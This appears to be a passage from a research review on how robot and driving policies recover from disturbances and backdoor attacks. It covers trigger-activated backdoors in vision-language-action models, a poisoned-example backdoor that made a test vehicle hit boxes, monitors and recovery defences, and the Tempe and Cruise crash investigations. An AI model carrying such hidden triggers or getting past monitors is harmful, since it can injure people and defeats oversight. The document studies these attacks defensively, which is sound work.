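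All the failed runs ran out of steps, and none lost an object off the edge of the workspace. On LIBERO-Long, the arm spent an average of 8.9 steps in contact with the scene under the patch, compared with 0.5 in undisturbed runs, so it may have pushed objects around, but they all stayed within reach. A longer time limit would have shown whether the policy was slow or permanently stuck. The distinction matters in a kitchen, where delivering a cup ten seconds late does little harm.

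The effect doesn't depend on predicting actions in chunks. The older OpenVLA policy predicts one action at a time, and its recovery rate still fell from 29.4% at the onset to 3.0% after the same two seconds. With a random patch, the rate fell from 55.9% to 42.4%. However, OpenVLA is weak even when undisturbed, completing 54% of the tasks, and each recovery rate comes from 33 or 34 runs.

### How soon help has to arrive

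A robot's owner can't always remove a patch or sticker, so Wu and colleagues also trained a recovery adapter, a small set of extra weights that helps the policy choose the right action with the patch still in view. They trained it on states that attacks had produced and from which the original policy succeeded without the patch but failed with it. In tests with new patches, they switched on the adapter either one or five chunks after the onset.

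| Defence | LIBERO-Long, on after 0.4 s | LIBERO-Long, on after 2 s | LIBERO-Goal, on after 0.4 s | LIBERO-Goal, on after 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Recovery adapter | 47.4% | 20.5% | 88.1% | 39.3% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 48.7% | 21.8% | 85.7% | 45.2% |

The last row shows a simpler method that pastes patches onto normal demonstrations. It did about as well, so training on states produced by attacks had no measurable benefit. The delay mattered much more than the choice of method. Waiting another 1.6 seconds lowered the adapter's score by 27 points on one suite and 49 on the other.

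These rates make the defence look better than it would be in practice, because the experimenters knew when the attack had begun and left out states from which the original policy couldn't recover. A real system has to detect the attack, and TMT's alarms for the gripper-opening backdoor came an average of 5.68 policy queries after the trigger. With only 26 LIBERO-Long runs and 28 LIBERO-Goal runs, each repeated for three trained versions, a difference of a few points is weak evidence.

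### Locked joints and half-run attacks

Longer disturbances are harder to recover from even when no attacker is involved. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked one joint of a simulated arm for a set number of steps, then released it and let the policy continue. The longer the joint had been locked, the fewer tasks the policy finished. They attribute this to the fault gradually moving the arm away from the states covered in the policy's training, so that a working joint no longer helps.

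The harm a fault does depends heavily on its location. When a joint stayed locked for the whole run, the VLA π0.5 completed between 0% and 86.9% of its LIBERO tasks, depending on the joint, compared with 96.6% on a healthy arm. The joint that reduced success to 0% when locked mainly moves the hand up and down.

A locked joint is an imperfect stand-in for a triggered action because it prevents a movement instead of causing a wrong one. Jo and colleagues found that locked joints and random errors in the commands lead the arm into clearly different states, so practice with one kind of disturbance may not prepare a policy for another.

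Their remedy works during the fault instead of after it. A second model uses recent joint movements to estimate which joint is faulty, and adjusts the policy's commands to keep the hand near its normal path. With one joint locked, this raised π0.5's average success rate across the seven joints from 48.4% to 55.2%. When a real arm had to move a bowl with either of two joints locked, the policy alone failed every trial, and the corrected version succeeded in most. The method doesn't change the gripper command, so it would not stop a forced release.

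Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, timed their attacks much more coarsely, slightly altering the camera images during only the first half or only the second half of a run. Attacking only the first half tests whether the policy recovers once the attack stops. They tested four world-model agents, which learn to predict the consequences of their actions and have a recurrent memory. Across 20 simulated tasks, early or frequent attacks were especially harmful.

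That result is consistent with poor recovery, but there are other explanations. The agents' memory may still have held traces of the altered images. Zhang and colleagues designed the first-half attack partly to reveal this effect. In addition, ten of the tasks are scored by reward collected along the way, so an agent that recovered instantly at the halfway point would still have lost reward in the first half. Resetting the memory at the halfway point and counting only the reward earned afterward would show how much of the damage was physical.

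### One push or one slip

Two seconds of wrong actions is a long time compared with one control step. A single shove is a closer match to one wrong action, and *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) tested ten policies on shoves and other sudden changes. It builds on *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which compared pairs of runs with identical actions until something changed in one of them. The success rates of all fourteen policies in *LIBERO-MAX* fell by between 11 and 26 points. But those were changes such as a moved object or a shifted camera, after which the policy has to finish the task under different conditions.

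CALVIN gives the robot chains of five instructions, with up to 360 steps for each. Pakdamansavoji ran every case three times, with identical actions until the affected instruction began. In the base run (B) nothing changed. In the second run (P) the change was there from the start of the instruction, and in the third (M) it arrived while the robot was moving. With $Y$ as 1 for success on that instruction and 0 for failure, the loss splits into two parts:

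$$Y^M-Y^B=(Y^P-Y^B)+(Y^M-Y^P).$$

The first bracket is the cost of working in the changed world, and the second is the effect of meeting the change in mid-motion.

Two of the changes, a push and a slip, each happened once and then ended. A push moved the hand 5 or 10 centimetres sideways, along with any block it was holding, and a slip dropped a held block onto the table. When they occurred, a push lowered success on the instruction by 5.6 points (95% interval 2.7 to 8.8) and a slip lowered it by 4.9 points (1.7 to 8.5). A 10-centimetre push lowered success slightly more than a 5-centimetre one.

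The slip figure is based on very few failures. A slip could only happen when the gripper was holding a block, which was true in 11 to 26 of the 49 cases per policy. Based on the published success rates, the ten policies together lost a net eight tasks in 182 slips. One policy lost three of those eight, and five policies lost none. For the policy with 11 slips, a single task changes the success rate by 9 percentage points. The push figure is more reliable, with a net loss of about 42 tasks in 740 pushes, but it also varies between policies. One policy lost 11 tasks out of 85, and another finished three more tasks with the pushes than without them.

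These averages are also low partly because few things in the scene could go permanently wrong. The blocks don't break, and dropped blocks landed on the table within the arm's reach. One of the benchmark's makers inspected 54 pushes and 26 slips, and every task still looked possible to finish. The score also doesn't count anything the arm hit on the way. The tests measure how well policies recover when recovery is possible, but provide little evidence of how often it is possible.

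For physical changes as a group, having the change occur in mid-motion rather than at the start of the instruction made no detectable difference (−0.6 points, with an interval from −2.2 to +0.9). This doesn't contradict the experiments on critical states, because nobody searched for the worst moment to introduce the change. Most of the physical changes were also lasting ones, such as a moved target or a new obstacle. For pushes and slips, the matching run was similar but not identical. For example, the run matched to a slip began with the block already lying on the table.

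In a smaller exploratory test, a block was moved and then put back 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps later. The success rate of one policy, MoDE, fell by 4.4 percentage points at delays of 2 and 5 steps, 8.9 points at 10 steps and 15.6 points at 20. Another policy, FLOWER, showed no loss at 10 or 20 steps, and a third showed no clear trend. Each figure comes from fewer than 50 cases. At the 20-step delay, the block was sometimes not put back because the robot was touching it.

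After a target block moved permanently, the hand turned towards the new position within a few steps in both failed and successful runs. The hand passed through the block's old position in only 27 of the 150 failures, so most failures did not come from failing to detect the change.

Queued actions can prolong a triggered error, but they sometimes protected a run. Policies lost 5.4 fewer points when the camera view deteriorated in mid-motion than when it was bad from the start of the instruction. For X-VLA, which carries out 20 actions before it processes a new image, most of this advantage came from actions already planned from the clean image. By the same logic, a trigger that appears and disappears between two processed images has no effect.

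Pakdamansavoji also found that policies which had coped with a change were 5.0 to 16.8 percentage points less likely to complete the next instruction. In 5,839 of the 6,518 cases, the change was still there during the next instruction, and only the other 679 were pushes or slips. The drop therefore doesn't prove that a mistake keeps doing harm after it seems repaired. When all three runs completed the affected instruction, success on the next one was 85.5% with no change, 78.0% with the change present from the start and 77.5% with the change made in mid-motion. Most of the drop seems to come from working in a changed scene, and a one-off push doesn't change the scene unless it displaces something.

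### Starting from a real mishap

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much worse recovery in *LIBERO-Recover* than the five-point loss after a slip would suggest. They ran six kinds of policy on LIBERO tasks, collected 2,178 states in which something had gone wrong, such as a missed grasp or a toppled object, and tested whether policies could finish the task from there. They sorted the states by what recovery requires. The table gives the results for their version of OpenVLA-OFT, which completed 94.5% to 98.4% of tasks, depending on the suite, from the normal starting positions.

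| What recovery requires | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying the same action again | 40.8% | 56.4% | 56.9% | 39.4% |
| Adapting the action to a slightly changed object | 12.1% | 41.9% | 30.8% | 20.6% |
| Restoring the object first, such as a displaced bowl | 12.8% | 25.1% | 8.9% | 10.1% |
| Clearing something else out of the way | 8.6% | 7.9% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

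The exact figures may be unreliable, because seven of the sixteen results for another policy, π0, match OpenVLA-OFT's to the first decimal place, which is hard to explain by chance. The general pattern doesn't depend on those entries, since no policy in any suite recovered more than 12.4% of the time when it had to clear an obstruction.

The big gap between this benchmark and CALVIN-MAX comes largely from how their starting states were selected. Pakdamansavoji's rules set the moment of a slip without regard to how the run would end, whereas Liu and colleagues chose states because a policy had already gone wrong there. If a policy recovers from 95 slips in 100, the first method gives a recovery rate of 95%, while the second would draw most of its cases from the five failures. The first kind of figure is the better guide when a robot meets a trigger by chance. If an attacker has watched the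 robot fail and places the trigger accordingly, the recovery rate may be closer to the second.

The restarts were also less exact than those of Wu and colleagues. Liu's team moved loose objects by up to 2 centimetres and began half of the trials with the gripper open and half with it fully closed, regardless of its earlier position. A policy that normally starts with an open gripper may fail to open a closed one first.

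Some of the filmed failures show policies recovering poorly from errors. In one, the robot misses a black bowl and then moves its empty gripper along the usual route to the plate, as if it held the bowl. In another, a bowl stands between the gripper and a wine bottle, and the policy reaches for the bottle anyway and knocks into the bowl again. If a policy like the first were forced to release an object in mid-carry, it would presumably continue to the destination without it. These are single examples with no reported frequency, and a policy could instead try to grasp the object again after DropVLA's trigger forces a release.

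Repeated attempts can make matters worse. In one run of a bowl-stacking task, Liu and colleagues saved the simulator's state every 20 steps and restarted the same policy from each saved state. The policy finished the task from the two states saved before the mishap, but from none of the later ones. This is close to the restart experiment that would measure V − Q, but it covers only one run and doesn't compare two actions from the same state.

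Recovery rates fell as the number of actions carried out per observation rose from 4 to 32, or from 0.2 to 1.6 seconds at 20 steps per second. Carrying out actions in chunks can keep a policy from amplifying small errors, as imitation learning theory predicts, but if the arm misses a bowl, the policy can't respond to the miss until its next observation.

Four people steered the arm through 3,184 recoveries from 413 failed states, which shows that an expert could often recover from such states. The expert-based bound $u$ can therefore be small even where the policy alone nearly always fails. Adding these demonstrations to OpenVLA-OFT's training raised its recovery rate on LIBERO-100 only from 19.3% to 23.6% and lowered its success on the normal tasks from 94.5% to 91.6%.

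### Recovery by a backdoored policy

None of these experiments used a backdoored policy. Wu and colleagues name the studies by Jo's and Zhang's teams as the closest to their own, and neither involves a backdoor. The robot-arm backdoor experiments discussed earlier don't test recovery after the trigger ends either. In DropVLA, for example, the trigger stayed on until the bowl had fallen. Gong and colleagues ended their trigger partway through runs with simulated walking robots, but their figures for lost reward include the triggered steps.

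A backdoored policy could well recover less often than an untampered one. Its normal test scores come almost entirely from runs that stay on course, so they are weak evidence of how it behaves two centimetres off course. The altered demonstrations may even have taught it the wrong response there. If the backdoor makes the hand drift, most off-course states in the training data may be followed by more drift. The policy might then learn to keep drifting whenever it is off course, whether or not the trigger is in view.

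The test suggested earlier for lingering malicious behaviour, in which a clean policy starts from a copy of the physical state, would also settle this if both policies then ran to the end of the task. A third run, with a random error of the same size in place of the triggered action, would show whether the attacker's choice of action mattered.

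## Evidence from real vehicles: road tests and accident investigations

All the car crashes described so far happened in simulators. Researchers can also let a full-sized vehicle with real brakes and cameras hit a soft obstacle in a closed test zone.

### A backdoored vehicle and a cardboard box

*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested a backdoor on a PIXLOOP-Hooke, a commercial self-driving chassis. A language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, turned a written instruction into a short program that called ready-made driving functions. The researchers had altered some of the worked examples given to the model, so that an instruction containing a word such as "slowly" led it to call a function with hidden malicious code. That code took effect only when the camera detected the trigger, a "helmet dog" the size of a sheet of A4 paper.

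The instruction was "Go straight slowly and stop behind the box". The vehicle stopped before the cardboard boxes in all ten runs without the trigger, but hit them in eight of the ten runs with it. In the other two, the camera system failed to recognise the trigger because of its distance and angle. Recognition failures may also have limited the red dot trigger on the real robot arm. With only ten runs, the true collision rate with the trigger could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

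The hidden behaviour was in ordinary code rather than a learned control policy, and that code runs once the camera system recognises the dog. The trial is therefore better evidence of what follows a wrong command than of how reliably a learned policy would produce one. It also does not isolate a single action. Liu and colleagues print a similar program in which the malicious function runs repeatedly and checks for the dog each time.

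In three of the eight collisions, the vehicle began to warn and brake in the last 0.5 seconds before impact. Liu and colleagues note that this is far too late for a human driver, who needs about 2.5 seconds to react. Braking at 8 m/s² for half a second also reduces the vehicle's speed by only 4 m/s (14 km/h).

The collisions with boxes show that nothing else in the vehicle overrode the wrong command in time. They are much weaker evidence about injuries in traffic, because Liu and colleagues don't report the vehicle's speed before or at impact. A vehicle moving at walking pace might bruise a pedestrian in the box's place, but one moving at 50 km/h could kill them. In traffic, a pedestrian might also jump clear, and a sudden swerve could cause a second crash with a car in the next lane, but neither could happen in an empty test zone.

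Liu and colleagues tested a safeguard on Jetbots, small robot cars that drove at 1 km/h in the main tests. A separate monitor stopped the car when its driving looked too risky. In 20 tests, the monitor cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 25% but also reduced normal performance by 10%.

### Accidents without an attacker

Investigators would find it hard to tell from accident records whether a backdoor had caused a crash. The log could show every sensor and motor working properly while the software chose the wrong action. Ordinary design mistakes can leave the same kind of log, as they did in accidents in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023, which investigators traced to causes other than an attack. These cases show the physical harm a wrong decision can cause, but they don't indicate how likely a backdoor is.

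### Tempe: one second without braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The table follows the vehicle's log, as given in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

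| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph (19.8 m/s) | The software detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | about 45 mph (20 m/s) | The classification changed repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph (19.6 m/s) | The software registered an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it |
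| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) | The software registered an emergency and began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph (18.1 m/s) | The pause ended, an alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph (17.4 m/s) | The human operator took the steering wheel |

The car lost a little speed before the impact only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

Uber had programmed the pause, which it called action suppression, because it was worried about false alarms. The software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. After that, it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision without braking at more than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. Otherwise, it did not brake hard even to soften the impact.

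Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. Local police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g (9.0 m/s²) on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Full braking at that moment could therefore just have prevented the collision, if the brakes had responded instantly. By the end of the one-second pause, only about 3.5 metres remained, and full braking would have lowered the impact speed only to about 36 mph.

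However, removing the pause would have been decisive only if the car had also been allowed to use its full braking power. Within Uber's limits, the car needed about 40 metres to stop, mostly because the braking had to build up so slowly. If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact within those limits, it would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph.

The perception errors before the pause had wasted far more time than the pause itself. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's movement history, so it kept predicting that the pedestrian would stay still or travel along the next lane. It also had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its later software would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. The car was then at least 76 metres away, and steady braking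 at about 2.6 m/s², less than a third of the brakes' maximum, would have stopped it in time.

The car also lacked Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the accident with its system on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and assuming ideal sensors. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to get past, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's system braked only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software registered an emergency, so most of its advantage came from braking hard immediately.

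The operator should have been the other safeguard, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The software did not sound an alarm until the pause ended.

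A backdoor that suppressed braking for one second could have done the same damage at the same spot.

### San Francisco: moving again after stopping

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the accident in a report that Cruise (2024) published. The taxi was travelling at 19.1 mph when it began to brake, 0.25 seconds before it reached her, and at 18.6 mph (8.3 m/s) when it hit her. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

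The taxi stayed still for about a twentieth of a second. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the published timelines and put the start of the next movement at 1.83 seconds. The taxi then tried to pull over with the pedestrian trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (3.4 m/s) before its final stop, 8.8 seconds after the impact.

This wrong decision is unusually easy to isolate, because the car had a harmless alternative, which was to stay where it was. Instead, it dragged the pedestrian six metres. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car would have remained stationary with updated software. The injuries from the dragging are harder to separate from those caused by the two earlier impacts. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), which halted Cruise's commercial operations, states only that the manoeuvre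 "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury to a pedestrian".

Two errors led to the decision to pull over. The software got the pedestrian's position wrong, so it classified the collision as a side impact, which called for pulling over instead of an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge. Avoiding either error would probably have kept the car still.

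A single decision then governed the car's movement for seven seconds, or about 140 control steps of 0.05 seconds. At 3.8 seconds a wheel began to spin because the pedestrian's body was resisting the car's motion. At 5.8 seconds feedback from the wheels showed a large enough mismatch in their rotations to make the software stop the car. Stopping took another three seconds, whereas hard braking from the car's top speed during the manoeuvre would have taken less than half a second. Koopman notes that the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 metres) if the software had not stopped it.

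The feedback limited the harm only because the car detected wheel slip. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. A control loop can correct only the errors that its software registers. If the pedestrian's body had impeded the wheels less, the car might have completed its manoeuvre.

Whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her in the first place is disputed. Cruise called the impact unavoidable. Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds beforehand would have prevented it. She landed in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead, at that moment, so software that waited until she was in the lane would have had to react instantly. Exponent also concluded that the impact might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile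 with the 0.78-second figure, because the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, which left more than two seconds to start braking.

Koopman puts more weight on the software's failure to anticipate a collision between the pedestrian and the Nissan. It was tracking both, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. The taxi had also sped up by about 8 mph a few seconds earlier, while she was crossing its lane. These failures help explain the first impact but don't excuse the pull-over. Exponent itself found that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact of some kind and investigated before driving on.

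The car did not have to wait for a person to check before it moved again. Staff at a remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to its video within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least their permission to move. Waiting would have done very little harm, because the car was standing still. In Tempe, the car waited one second while travelling at 43 mph, and after that it could no longer stop in time. Delaying an action until someone has checked it therefore helps only when the machine is safe in the meantime, as a gripper usually is while it holds a bowl above a plate.

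Cruise's cars often pulled over after a collision to get out of traffic, so a monitor that looked only for unusual commands would probably miss a backdoor that triggered the same manoeuvre at the wrong moment. To catch it, the monitor would have to take into account whether somebody was under the car.

Cruise estimated that its software fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The recall covered 950 vehicles, and Cruise has since ceased operating, according to the federal vehicle-safety regulator's closing summary of its investigation (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025). The estimate is low because such a collision required a rare coincidence, like a pedestrian lying low in the car's path. It doesn't apply to a backdoor, because an attacker can choose a common situation as the trigger or create the rare one on purpose.
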